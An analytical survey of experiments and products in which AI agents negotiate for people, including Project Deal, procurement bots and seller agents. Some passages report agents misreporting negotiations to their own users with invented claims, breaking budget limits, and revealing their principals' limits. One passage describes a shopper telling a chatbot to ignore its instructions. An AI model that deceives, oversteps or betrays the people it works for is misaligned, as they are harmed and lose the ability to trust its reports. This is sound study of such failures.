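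Agents gained most from having a user when they haggled over a price or divided a sum of money. Having a user made no significant difference in two games that involved dividing several kinds of item, which suggests that users made agents firmer but not better at finding trades. GPT-5.6 Terra, a recent OpenAI model, simulated the users, so a weak agent may have been taking advice from a better negotiator. Agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, gained 19.0%, compared with 9.6% for agents running on GPT-5.6 Terra itself.

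### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which AI agents traded people's own belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office volunteered to have agents trade for them. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they might sell or buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers became the agent's instructions. Each employee had a budget of $100, which the company paid out afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for what the agent had bought and sold.

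The market ran for a week on Slack. Software gave the agents turns in random order, and on each turn an agent could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. The agents had to find their own trading partners and negotiate in ordinary language. They could not consult their owners, who could not intervene.

Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time and told participants which one was real only after they had completed a survey.

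| Market | Agents | Participants could watch | Goods changed hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best model | Yes | Yes |
| B | Opus 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, at random | Yes | No |
| C | Opus 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, at random | No | No |
| D | All Opus 4.5 | No | No |

In the real market, the agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. The items ranged from a snowboard to 19 ping-pong balls, and one agent arranged for a colleague of its owner to spend a day with the owner's dog.

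Markets B and C show what difference the model made. The last column of the table gives the chance of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two models were equally good.

| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
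| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

The price estimates compare sales of the same item across the markets, so they would not be skewed if Opus agents had better things to sell. In one case, a seller's agent sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 when it ran on Opus and $38 when it ran on Haiku.

A difference of about $2.50 is substantial when the median price is $12 and the mean is about $20. The average person took part in five or six deals per market, so a person with the weaker model would have lost roughly $14 on prices and missed some deals.

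Opus agents may have taken some of those extra deals from Haiku agents. The real market, where every agent ran on Opus, had 186 deals, while the other three averaged about 199. Anthropic's report doesn't give separate totals for those three, but it contains no sign that adding weaker agents reduced the total number of deals.

### No market run by people

Project Deal had no comparison market in which the employees traded for themselves. It therefore shows that agents can run a small market, but not that they do better than people would with an office noticeboard. The number of deals is also a poor measure of value, because the purchase of the duplicate snowboard counts as much as any other deal.

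Participants liked the experiment, and 46% said they would pay for a service like it. But they were volunteers from the company that makes the agents, and they were trading with colleagues. One told Claude that he wanted his coworkers to think of him as nice and "not a haggler". A market of strangers or companies would probably put more pressure on the agents.

Self-selection is less of a problem for the comparison between Opus and Haiku, because Anthropic assigned the models at random. But it still makes the size of the gap hard to generalize. Opus's advantage might be smaller in a market where sellers post firm prices, or much larger against a counterpart that is trying to trick a weak agent.

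Anthropic also tested whether asking an agent to bargain hard helped, and found no significant effect. Items from sellers who gave such instructions were about five percentage points more likely to sell, but that could easily be chance. Those that sold went for about $6 more, but these sellers had also asked for about $26 more in their interviews, and the price difference was no longer significant once Anthropic accounted for this. Buyers who told their agents to negotiate hard did not pay less. The agents seem to have followed instructions about style, since one negotiated throughout as a down-on-his-luck cowboy at its owner's request.

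### When people write the instructions

In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra reached a very different conclusion about instructions. They asked people to write prompts for agents that would negotiate the sale of a used 2020 Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so they had $4,000 to divide.

Each participant wrote one prompt for a buyer's agent and one for a seller's agent, and could test both as often as they liked before submitting them. Participants also saw examples of good and bad prompts. According to Bronevetsky's 2026 notes on a talk by Imas, the bad prompts only set strict price limits, while the good prompts described a strategy and overall goals. Participants earned a bonus equal to a thousandth of their agents' average surplus, so someone whose agents averaged half of the available surplus earned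 $2.

A separate group bargained with one another over the same car, in real time and under the same general rules. eLLMo's *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets* reports that 299 people wrote prompts and 304 negotiated themselves. eLLMo sells simulated shoppers built from written descriptions, so it has an interest in the finding that prompts matter, but its main figures match those in Imas's slides and Bronevetsky's notes.

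The variance of the outcomes was 16.5% higher among agents than among people, even though everyone in the experiment had the same goal and the same information, and the agents all ran on the same model. People split the $4,000 equally in about 35% of cases, compared with about 14% for agents.

A variance 16.5% higher means that a typical deal landed only about 8% further from the average. The drop in equal splits is more striking, and it fits people's attachment to even splits in the older experiments. A person has to propose a lopsided deal in real time, while an agent only carries out a plan that its principal wrote earlier.

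This comparison doesn't show whether agents are better negotiators than people. When two agents divide a fixed $4,000, one gains what the other loses, so their average can beat that of human pairs only if they reach a deal more often. To find out who is better, Imas and colleagues would have had to have agents bargain against people, which their slides list as the next phase.

### How much depends on the writer

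Each agent bargained with many others, so the researchers could separate the effect of a prompt from the luck of a single match. Who wrote the two prompts accounted for about 73% of the variation in outcomes, and the rest came from the model's randomness and how particular prompts interacted.

The writers' demographics, personality and other measured traits explained about 17% of the variation in outcomes, and a numerical summary of their prompts' wording explained 63%. Some of that variation is counted in both figures, so they can't be added together.

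The 73% doesn't measure how much a person's character shapes their agent, because each person wrote only one prompt per role and the experiment can't separate the person from that particular prompt. If the same people had written new prompts a week later, some might have done much better or worse. The 17% is better evidence of a link between outcomes and the kind of person who wrote the prompt.

Some of these links differed from those in human bargaining. Women did worse than men as sellers when they negotiated for themselves, but agents written by women did better as sellers than agents written by men. The agents had no information about the writer's gender, so the difference must have come through the prompts.

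*Agentic Interactions* (2026) uses the term "machine fluency" for the ability to instruct an agent so that it pursues one's own goal, and warns that this skill could become a new source of inequality. Two people could pay for the same model and have the same alternatives but get different prices because one writes better instructions.

The experiment may understate that problem because participants knew exactly what they wanted, which was the most money, whereas a real buyer may also care about color, mileage and delivery and struggle to explain how much each matters. But it may also overstate the problem, because a difference of a dollar or two in the bonus gave participants little reason to work on their prompts. People buying a real car would probably try harder, and some could copy a prompt that had already worked for others.

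### Whether instructions or models matter more

Anthropic found that the choice of model mattered but telling an agent to be tough did not. According to Imas's slides, however, the prompts mattered a great deal and changing the model made "not much of a difference". Anthropic acknowledges some tension between the findings, but they conflict less than they seem to.

Project Deal tested only the effect of an owner asking for aggressive bargaining, which Claude judged from the interviews. Imas and colleagues measured the effect of everything that differed between prompts. An instruction to be tough could be useless even if other parts of a prompt make a large difference. The MIT competition found roughly this pattern. Prompts alone made a large difference, but MIT Sloan reports that cold or ruthless agents tended to do worse.

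Anthropic's test was also not very precise. Its p-value implies that the data are compatible with aggressive buyers paying anywhere from about $3 less per item to about $4.50 more. A $3 saving would exceed the $2.45 that buyers saved by having Opus, so it is too early to conclude that the model mattered much more than the instructions.

The adjustment for asking prices may also hide part of the effect. Asking a high price is one of the simplest ways to bargain hard, and the agent's instructions included the owner's asking price. Anthropic compared sellers who had asked for similar amounts, which removed any gain from asking for more. But people who asked for more may have owned better things, in which case the unadjusted $6 would overstate the benefit.

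The two experiments also left different amounts of work to the model. The Camry agents had a playbook that their owners had tested, a known price range and a single counterpart. The agents in Project Deal had the results of a short interview and had to decide which of hundreds of items to pursue. It makes sense that a better model would help more in Project Deal. Researchers could check this by running the same prompts on several models in both kinds of market.

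### Unequal agents in consumer sales

A third experiment, *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), paired much less equal agents. The researchers, a different team from the one behind PieArena, had nine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba haggle over real cars, electronic devices and homes. Both sides knew the list price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. The researchers set the buyer's budget at five levels, from 20% below the wholesale cost to 20% above the list price.

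One experiment estimated what a weak agent costs its owner by pairing DeepSeek-R1, as the strong model, with three weaker models. Its table covers 39 cases in which every pairing reached a deal.

| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Average discount from the list price | Average price paid, compared with two strong agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | 2% higher |
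| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | 2% higher |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 1% higher |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | 14% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | 8% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | 7% lower |

Zhu, Sun and colleagues describe the last three rows as a profit loss of up to 14%, but that figure is the fall in the sale price, and profit would fall much further. Suppose a product has a list price of $100 and costs the seller $80. The seller makes $14 if a strong agent gives a 6% discount, but $3 if a weak one gives 17%, which is almost 80% less.

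The buyers' losses look small partly because even a strong buyer got only 6% off against a strong seller, so a buyer who paid the full list price would have overpaid by less than 7%. GPT-3.5 got about half the discount that DeepSeek-R1 did. The average sale was also worth about $1.4 million, so homes must dominate the price comparison, and the result could be different for cheaper items such as headphones.

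The models in this experiment are old, and GPT-3.5 was already obsolete when the paper appeared. Few people would now choose it to negotiate with a strong model. The Opus and Haiku models in Project Deal came out within a few weeks of each other, so that experiment better shows the gap between agents that people might use at the same time. But the older experiment compares model sizes more cleanly, because its six Qwen2.5 models differed mainly in their number of parameters. The larger ones got better prices as both buyers and sellers.

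### Agents that overspend

Some agents harmed their owners more directly by breaking the limits they had been given. This table shows how often agents did this across all five budget levels.

| Model | Bought above the budget | Sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.8% | 2.1% |
| o4-mini | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.7% | 0.5% |
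| GPT-4o-mini | 0.4% | 1.8% |

GPT-4o-mini kept to its budget better than the other models in the table, but it had the worst record on loss-making supply contracts, where the arithmetic was harder. A simple software check could block every purchase in the middle column, as long as the agent can't pay without passing it.

Software can't as easily stop buyers from overpaying within their budgets. Buyers with generous budgets often accepted the first price that fell within them, and their average discount was up to nine percentage points smaller than that of buyers with tight budgets. Some told the seller their budget when asked, although they had been instructed to avoid this unless necessary. The seller then raised its price towards that figure, sometimes above the list price, and the buyer accepted.

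A weak agent treats a spending limit as an amount its owner is happy to pay. In the experiments, people with more money overpaid as a result, while those with tight budgets ran a greater risk of buying things they couldn't afford, so a weak agent doesn't always hurt poor people most. A person with $30,000 in the bank who wants a $20,000 car would do better to tell the agent that the limit is $19,000.

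### Unequal agents, unequal deals

Across these experiments, differences between agents can produce unequal deals, but the source of the advantage varies. In Project Deal and the consumer sales, stronger models got better prices for their owners. In the Camry experiment, most of the difference came from the instructions. In the supply-chain negotiations of *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the split depended heavily on the model's provider, and the most capable models did not always get the largest share. The model with the best general reputation may therefore still be a poor negotiator.

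None of these experiments measured whether people who are already better off would get better agents. That seems likely where good models cost more. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) warns that people with resources could come to dominate others through their agents, and mentions remedies such as a baseline service for everyone. It leaves open whether such dominance would be worse than existing inequality. A shy person who now always pays the asking price could gain from even a mediocre agent, and Project Deal's results don't rule this out because everyone in it traded through an agent.

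### Whether people notice

People in Project Deal who had a weaker agent did not seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. They were 0.22 points more satisfied with Opus's deals on a seven-point scale, but the difference was not significant.

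The fairness averages are weaker evidence than they look. If the scale ran from favoring the buyer to favoring the seller, an agent that got good prices in both roles would raise the ratings in one role and lower them in the other, and its average could stay close to 4.

The survey also asked people to rank their results from the four markets. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. The difference isn't statistically significant, since at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus, but the sample is too small to rule out that a modest majority of people would notice a better agent.

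Still, participants could see all four sets of results when they answered, and 11 of the 28 preferred the weaker agent's. An ordinary customer sees only one result and doesn't know the other side's limit, so they can mistake a poor deal for a good one.

People may not choose the kind of help that earns them the most. In an experiment with 243 people, *Choose Your Agent* (2026) found that 44% preferred an AI adviser and 19% preferred a delegate that acted for them, but a group's total gains rose significantly only when its members had access to a delegate.

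In the games that Pan and colleagues ran, agents also misreported the negotiation to their own users in 13% of runs. One urged its user to take an offer by claiming that the seller refused to go lower, which the seller had never said. The rate was 46% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.3% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Agents that misreported earned no more than others, so the misreporting looks more like a failure than a tactic. Still, a user with a weak agent could get both a worse deal and a less accurate report of it.

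Other failures cannot be seen in the final terms. *Loyal Agents* (2026) describes a rental negotiation in which GPT-5.5 disclosed its user's budget and lease constraints. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) attribute the general problem to models' tendency to help whoever they are talking to, even when that person is negotiating against the user.

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested how common such failures are among 17 open-weight models. The models handled simulated disputes over refunds, bills, sales and similar matters, and software checked whether they kept to duties that the law imposes on human agents, such as staying within their authority and keeping confidences. They breached at least one duty in 48% of the agreements they reached. Depending on the model, they revealed their principal's limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations.

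In a separate check with a simple rule-based agent, one sentence that revealed the limit reduced the agent's gain from 70% of the best achievable surplus to nothing. That is a worst case, because Liu programmed the other side to offer exactly the limit as soon as it learned it. Liu also ran the models with their reasoning switched off or set low, so they would probably do better in normal use. But a principal whose limit had been revealed would see only an agreement within that limit, and might well be satisfied with it.

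Anthropic could detect the disadvantage in Project Deal because it had agents sell the same items in several markets. Someone who sells a bicycle once has no second market to compare with, and would need data from many other people's sales to find out that they had a poor agent.

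## Automated bargaining already in commercial use

Companies that sell bargaining software handle thousands of deals and could test different agents on similar ones, but very few have published such a comparison. As a result, most of what outsiders know about automated bargaining in real markets comes from companies describing their own products. The best-known deployments are in procurement, where firms buy from suppliers.

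### How Walmart's supplier negotiations work

Pactum sells software that negotiates with its clients' suppliers. Kahn (2021), in *This A.I. startup is saving Walmart and other big companies millions*, says the software targets the "long tail" of suppliers, whose contracts are each too small to interest a big company's negotiators but add up to a lot of money. Walmart was an early client. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* reports that Walmart now uses Pactum's language model agents for small contracts with thousands of suppliers.

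A round of negotiations goes roughly like this:

1. The buyer picks a group of suppliers and the terms to discuss. At Walmart these include payment terms and price discounts, according to Procurement Magazine (2026).
2. The buyer's staff tell Pactum what they want on price, delivery, payment dates and quality guarantees, which of these they would trade for others, and which limits the software must not cross. Pactum's *Capture savings* adds that the limits can vary by region, category or business unit.
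3. Each supplier talks to a chatbot at a time that suits them. The chatbot asks them to choose between alternatives, and their answers show what they care about.
4. The software looks for the package that is worth most to the buyer and that the supplier should still find satisfactory.
5. Anything outside the limits goes to the buyer's staff.

The questions in the third step can uncover trades like Ruth and Omar's. Suppose a supplier sends Walmart $100,000 of invoices a year, waits 60 days for payment, and borrows at 12% to cover the gap. Getting paid 30 days sooner would save it about $990. If Walmart can borrow at 6%, paying sooner would cost it about $490. A 0.75% discount in exchange for the faster payment would leave each side about $250 better off.

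Staff constrain the negotiation before the software starts by choosing the other party, listing the terms and deciding what each is worth. If a supplier raises something new, a person handles it. The two sides will still meet again, which is the one feature of an open-ended negotiation that the buyer can't remove. *Pactum's AI Contract Negotiations*, a Thunderbird School of Global Management teaching case on the pilots at Walmart and Maersk, mentions both savings and difficulties in maintaining supplier relationships.

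Firms differ in how much they let the software decide. In *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, Revilla and Saenz (2025) place Walmart at the fully autonomous end and Maersk and Vodafone in the middle. The table also includes Honeywell, the subject of Pactum's *How Honeywell is Running Autonomous Procurement at Enterprise Scale*.

| Company | What the software negotiates | What people do | Reported result |
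|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart | Payment terms, discounts, and restocking terms for low-margin goods | Set limits; approve nothing in some restocking deals | 82% of suppliers in one campaign preferred it to a person |
| Honeywell | Payment terms, rebates, discounts on single items | Set limits and handle exceptions | More than 2,500 negotiations; payment terms 10% better |
| Maersk | Freight services | Approve the final agreement | Better prices after more rounds with the same supplier |
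| Vodafone | Maintenance and operations contracts | Make the critical decisions | "Significant savings" |

Only Honeywell's row contains a figure for better terms, and "better" presumably means Honeywell pays later. Two newer accounts give no savings or deal rates. MIT Sloan said in June 2026 that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI negotiators at scale, and PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) added that the terms are binding.

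Maersk planned a pilot of the software in 2021 to learn when negotiations would work better than auctions. Jacob Gorm Larsen, then its head of digital procurement, told Kahn that an auction on price alone reveals little about what suppliers want on delivery or payment, and that it can drive away a supplier who charges more but offers better service.

### Compared with no negotiation at all

Comparing the software's bargaining with a professional buyer's makes little sense for small suppliers, because no professional buyer would have negotiated with them. According to a June 2026 interview about Pactum in Procurement Magazine, companies don't negotiate with the vast majority of their suppliers because they lack the staff. Honeywell likewise had hundreds of contracts that took too long to negotiate by hand.

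Even a small saving can pay for the software. Honeywell's negotiations cover about $500 million of spending, or roughly $200,000 each, so a 1% saving would be worth about $2,000 per negotiation. In 2021, Pactum offered a plan that charged $120,000 a year plus $600 to $6,500 for each successful negotiation. A client with negotiations like Honeywell's would make money on a 1% saving at the lower fee, but would need to save more than 3% at the higher one.

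But when a firm and its supplier don't negotiate, they usually keep trading on the old terms, whereas the large losses in the used-car auctions came from sales that never happened. If an existing Walmart supplier agrees to a 3% discount, that transfers money to Walmart without creating any value, unless the supplier gets something it wants more in return. A firm can therefore save a lot through automated bargaining while the total surplus hardly changes, and its reported savings don't show whether the bargaining created value or only transferred money from suppliers.

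Revilla and Saenz say that companies now also use AI in key procurement decisions. People used to negotiate those contracts, so it is no longer enough for AI to be better than nothing.

### What Pactum's figures are worth

Martin Rand, Pactum's chief executive, told Kahn in 2021 that a large customer like Walmart gained 2.8% to 6.8% in profitability from each deal, and that one company was making an extra $1.5 million a month. More recently, Pactum's *Enterprise procurement, already autonomous* says that more than 50 large companies run $55 billion of spending through its software and typically cut costs by 1% to 7%. Pactum's *Indirect procurement Run autonomously* claims average savings of 11% when suppliers compete for a purchase and 5.2% when there is only one.

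If those averages are right, competition may account for a good part of the savings. Collecting several quotes lowers the price even if nobody bargains. The two kinds of purchase may also differ in other ways.

The size of a saving also depends on which price the new one is compared with. If Pactum measures from the supplier's first quote, a supplier who expects a chatbot to ask for 5% off can add 5% to the quote. The client would then record a saving every year and pay the same price as before. Averages over completed deals leave out suppliers who refused or never replied. Pactum reports that 80% of Honeywell's suppliers "actively engaged", which may include suppliers who didn't agree to a deal.

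The Honeywell page also shows how misleading a selected case can be. It describes one negotiation that saved $65,000 and suggests multiplying that by 2,500. That would give more than $160 million, about a third of all the spending involved. At Pactum's own typical savings rate of 1% to 7%, the total would be $5 million to $35 million.

Besides the 82% at Walmart, 90% of suppliers at Veritiv, a packaging distributor, called the chatbot negotiation the easiest they had ever had. But these suppliers were answering questions about a customer whose business they wanted to keep. Many had probably never had a proper negotiation with a person at that company, and Rand himself told Kahn that some felt more "heard" by the bot for this reason. Small suppliers could plausibly prefer a chatbot to no negotiation at all. Suppliers may also have found the negotiation easy because the buyer didn't ask for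 much.

### An independent test on Alibaba

One field experiment in procurement did have a comparison group. For *AI and Procurement*, Cui, Li and Zhang (2022) worked with a Chinese company that buys car accessories on 1688, Alibaba's wholesale platform. The company asked suppliers for prices through male buyers, female buyers and a chatbot. In some requests, it also told the supplier that a smart algorithm was helping it choose whom to buy from. Emory Business reports the average discounts in *If we deploy automation without thinking strategically about intelligence*. The first set came from just under 4,000 quotes.

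| Who asked for the price | Plain request | With the smart algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Man | 20.96% | 21.04% |
| Woman | 19.15% | 18.76% |
| Chatbot | 18.01% | 22.57% |

The plain chatbot got the worst price, which fits the lower offers people made to machines in the laboratory. The message about the algorithm raised the chatbot's discount by more than four percentage points but made almost no difference for human buyers. Emory Business attributes this to suppliers believing that a smart bot knows the market. Suppliers may also have taken the message as a warning that the bot would pick the cheapest quote, although they apparently didn't take it that way when a person sent it.

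A single sentence therefore changed the chatbot's results more than replacing the chatbot with a person did. The chatbot's manner during the talks could also matter, as it did in Herold and colleagues' experiments. But the suppliers on 1688 only quoted prices, and nobody haggled. They were also reacting to chatbots from before ChatGPT, so they might treat a bot quite differently now.

### Bots that haggle with shoppers

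Nibble, a British startup founded in 2020, sells online shops a chatbot that bargains with customers. *To get a discount from this mattress company, you have to negotiate* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reports that George McGowan, a software engineer, told the chatbot to ignore its instructions and sell him a £940 mattress for £500. It refused, but he then got the price down to £870. Another shopper bargained as hard as he could and reached £862.

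Nibble works within a maximum discount for each product, a limit that Anthropic's shopkeeping agent Claudius didn't have. At the furniture seller Industry West, shoppers can negotiate on 70% to 80% of the products, according to Digital Commerce 360. If they reach a deal, Nibble generates a personal code that expires within 48 hours. The limit makes Nibble safer than Claudius but leaves it little to bargain about. McGowan expected people to share guides to getting the best price. If they did, Nibble would end up giving shoppers the maximum discount, and the bargaining would only slow the sale.

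Of the shoppers who start a negotiation at Industry West, 28% reach an agreement, and 11% of those go on to buy, or about 3% of everyone who starts. The average agreed discount is below the 20% that the shop offers new customers for an email address. The company's marketing chief was happy with this, but it isn't clear that he should be, since that depends on how many of these buyers would have bought anyway, and at what price.

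Suppose 100 people haggle with Nibble over a $500 chair that costs the shop $300. Three of them buy it at 15% off, which earns the shop a profit of $375, or about $350 after Nibble's 2% fee. If two of them would otherwise have paid full price and the third would not have bought it, the shop would have made $400 without Nibble. The bot would have increased sales by half but reduced profit by about $50. If all three would otherwise have used the 20% code, the shop would have made $300 without Nibble, so the bot would have increased profit by about $50.

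It is unclear whether Nibble has become popular with sellers. It had sold its software to more than 200 of them by July 2024, but Store Leads, which tracks online shops, counts 136 Shopify shops that use it, about a fifth fewer than a year earlier. Shops on other platforms could account for some of the gap between the 200 and the 136.

### Selling secondhand goods on Xianyu

Private sellers have more need of help than shops do. They are often busy when a buyer writes, and many dislike haggling or do it badly. Kong, Han and colleagues (2025), in *FishBargain*, describe an agent that Alibaba built for them on Xianyu, its secondhand marketplace. It has three parts:

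- A price extractor reads the conversation and calculates what the buyer is offering, including offers such as "How about a 20% discount?"
- A planner picks one of seven actions, such as making a counteroffer or rejecting the price, after considering what the buyer might do next. The software also picks a persuasive style at random.
- A generator draws a price from a range that depends on the buyer's latest offer and the seller's lowest price, and writes the message.

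Choosing the style at random is a little odd, because one style creates urgency by warning that the item may sell out or the price may rise, and the published design includes no check on whether that is true.

Kong and colleagues compared the full agent with a plain language model and with versions with only one added part. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each conversation ended in a deal and at what price. The last column gives the price on a scale from the seller's lowest acceptable price (0%) to the list price (100%).

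| Version | Ended in a deal | Average number of turns | Price between floor and list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain language model | 55.3% | 5.20 | 4.8% |
| With the price extractor only | 68.2% | 4.80 | 14.9% |
| With the action planner only | 56.1% | 5.36 | 11.3% |
| Full agent | 69.3% | 4.78 | 15.4% |

Almost all of the improvement came from reading the buyer's price correctly. Everything resembling negotiating skill then added about one percentage point to the deal rate.

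The full agent was still a weak bargainer. On this scale, it would sell a bicycle with a list price of $100 and a floor of $40 for about $49, and the plain model would sell it for about $43. Both conceded nearly all of the $60 between the list price and the floor. A seller might do better not to enter their true limit, as might buyers whose agents overpaid within their budgets.

Thousands of sellers have tried FishBargain, but Kong and colleagues don't compare its sales with what those sellers would have achieved on their own. An agent that replies immediately could easily help a seller who takes a day to reply, even if it bargains worse than the seller. Later work from Alibaba, *Evaluating Multi-Turn Bargain Skills in LLM-Based Seller Agents* (Wang, Chong and colleagues, 2025), introduces a benchmark of 3,014 tasks. The benchmark scores whether an agent keeps track of what a buyer wants,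 which is a useful skill, but it doesn't measure sales.

A better test on Xianyu took the buyer's side. Deng (2026), in *AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, registered a randomized trial in which 100 people would contact the sellers of 2,000 real listings. For each type of product, a participant picks four listings and a computer assigns one to each of these conditions:

- The person bargains alone.
- The person gets information from an AI.
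- The AI also writes the messages, and the person can't edit them.
- The AI writes the messages, and the person can edit them.

Because every participant bargains in all four ways, differences between good and bad hagglers largely cancel out. The third condition comes close to comparing an AI buyer with a human one, both bargaining with real sellers. The trial was due to end in May 2026, but no results had appeared by early December.

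Its main outcomes are whether the seller lowers the price and by how much. A drop from $100 to $90 counts as a success even if nobody buys the item, so the results will be better evidence about extracting concessions than about closing deals.

### Agents that buy for people

Car dealers bargain every day and most of their customers only every few years, so a car buyer should have a lot to gain from a good agent. CarEdge, an American company, offers an agent for this. Its chief executive, Zach Shefska, says in *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot* (Kern, 2026) that such an agent can gather written quotes, compare fees and spot differences between advertised and actual prices. CarEdge also advertises automated negotiation, but Shefska gives no figures on what customers save.

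Gathering quotes may well be the most valuable thing an agent does. It can write to 30 dealers as easily as to one, and a buyer with 30 quotes hardly needs to haggle. Any resulting saving would be just as welcome to the buyer, but it would not come from bargaining skill.

General shopping agents in late 2026 mostly don't bargain. PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026) reports that an agent can now put groceries in a cart and pay for them if the retailer gives it access. On October 21, Walmart announced a gateway for such agents, which EconoTimes' *Walmart Prepares AI Shopping Gateway With Customer Purchase Controls* (2026) describes as faster and more reliable than having them navigate its website. Sunil's *Walmart lets AI agents shop for customers* (2026) reports that customers can require agents to get their approval for purchases, and contrasts Walmart's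 approach with Amazon's efforts to block outside agents.

None of these accounts mentions haggling. Walmart uses software to negotiate prices with its suppliers, but a shopper's agent pays the posted price. Of the systems on sale, Pactum, Nibble and FishBargain clearly make and answer offers, and CarEdge probably does, while the rest search, compare and pay.

### What a fair trial would measure

Selling is a good model for bargaining because it is similar but easier to test. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a trial of Javo, a sales agent, on 100 websites. The trial randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to see no agent, Javo, or an agent running on a leading general model. Twenty of the sites also included human sales staff in the comparison. Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with no agent (95% confidence interval: 5.1% to 14.9%).

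That figure avoids most of the problems with Nibble's and Pactum's because it covers every visitor, including those who never opened the chat, and deducts refunds and cancellations. Javo did about as well as human staff. Of the people it chatted with, 11.26% bought something or became a qualified lead, compared with 11.20% for staff, and each conversation cost 1.8% as much. This comparison is weaker because people chose whether to start a chat, and those who chose to talk to a bot may differ from those who chose to talk to staff. Tannenbaum's company sells Javo, so an outside replication would be valuable. Javo could not offer discounts beyond the site's policy, so the trial doesn't show whether it can bargain.

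A procurement version would randomly assign suppliers to the software, a human buyer or no negotiation. It would count every supplier the firm contacted, whether or not they agreed, and measure what the firm paid over the next year or two, including the software's fees and staff time. It would also track late deliveries, quality problems, how many suppliers left, and the first quotes the remaining suppliers gave the next time. To find out whether the deals created value or only moved it between the firm and its suppliers, the researchers would also need the suppliers' costs, perhaps from a smaller group willing to share them.

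Such a trial is quite feasible. If price changes normally vary between suppliers with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, detecting a 2% saving with 80% probability would take about 390 suppliers in each group. Honeywell has already run more than twice as many negotiations as the three groups would need in total. Pactum suggests that new clients start with a pilot of around 150 suppliers. Divided among three groups, that would put only 50 in each, and the smallest saving the pilot could detect with the same probability would be about 5.6%.

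## Law, market power and fairness when agents bargain

A trial like that would show a firm how much its software saves, but it would show less about whether anyone else is better off, because an agent can save money by making new deals possible or by bargaining harder over deals that would have happened anyway. Courts and lawmakers also have to decide who pays for an agent's mistakes and how far it may bluff.

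### Deals that are now too small to negotiate

In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) make the economic case for bargaining agents. The title refers to Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that the costs of using a market, such as learning prices and negotiating terms, shape how firms organize themselves. If agents do this work for almost nothing, people can negotiate over things that are not worth their time today.

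Suppose a shop could save $12 by delivering a sofa on Tuesday, when its van is nearby, but the customer has asked for Saturday. Switching would inconvenience her by about $4, so the two could gain $8 between them. If arranging the switch takes ten minutes of each person's time, valued at $5 apiece, the $10 of time exceeds the gain. Two agents that cost 10 cents each could arrange it and leave a gain of $7.80.

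The same agents could also haggle over the price. If the customer's agent gets $8 off the sofa, the customer saves $8 but the shop loses $8, and together they are 20 cents worse off. So cheap bargaining creates value only when it leads to trades or terms that people would otherwise have missed.

Agents can also bargain with many counterparts at once and start much earlier. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts negotiating in January 2026 for a summer 2027 rental. They expect people to use agents even when the resulting decisions are slightly worse, because the effort saved outweighs the loss in quality. This would help people who hate haggling and now pay the asking price.

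Most of this is conjecture, and Shahidi and colleagues call the overall effect on welfare an empirical question. They also warn that when AI makes job applications easy to write, employers can receive so many that they find it harder to pick the right person. A bicycle seller who gets 300 offers from agents has a similar problem, and may need an agent to read them.

AI advice can also make agreement harder. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks* complain that clients who consult AI have unrealistic expectations about their claims and second-guess their lawyers more often. The lawyers have an interest in the matter, and these clients use AI as an adviser, not a negotiator. But a client who overestimates a claim will refuse reasonable settlements whether a person or an AI negotiates for them.

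### Paying to keep the same share

The case against is that each side pays for a better agent only because the other side might. In the bicycle sale, suppose basic agents are free and two of them split the $60 surplus evenly. A better agent costs $5 and wins its owner $40 against a basic one, but two better agents also split the surplus evenly. The table shows what each side has left after paying for its agent.

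| | Seller uses the basic agent | Seller pays for the better agent |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer uses the basic agent | Buyer $30, seller $30 | Buyer $20, seller $35 |
| Buyer pays for the better agent | Buyer $35, seller $20 | Buyer $25, seller $25 |

Each side gains $5 by paying for an agent, whatever the other side does. So both pay, and each ends up with $25 instead of $30. Only part of the lost $10 is waste. If the two agents together cost $2 to run, the other $8 is profit for the companies that sell them.

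The result changes if better agents also reach more deals. If two basic agents agree 70% of the time and two better ones agree 90% of the time, the average surplus rises from $42 to $54. After $10 in fees, $44 remains, so the buyer and seller are slightly better off with the expensive agents.

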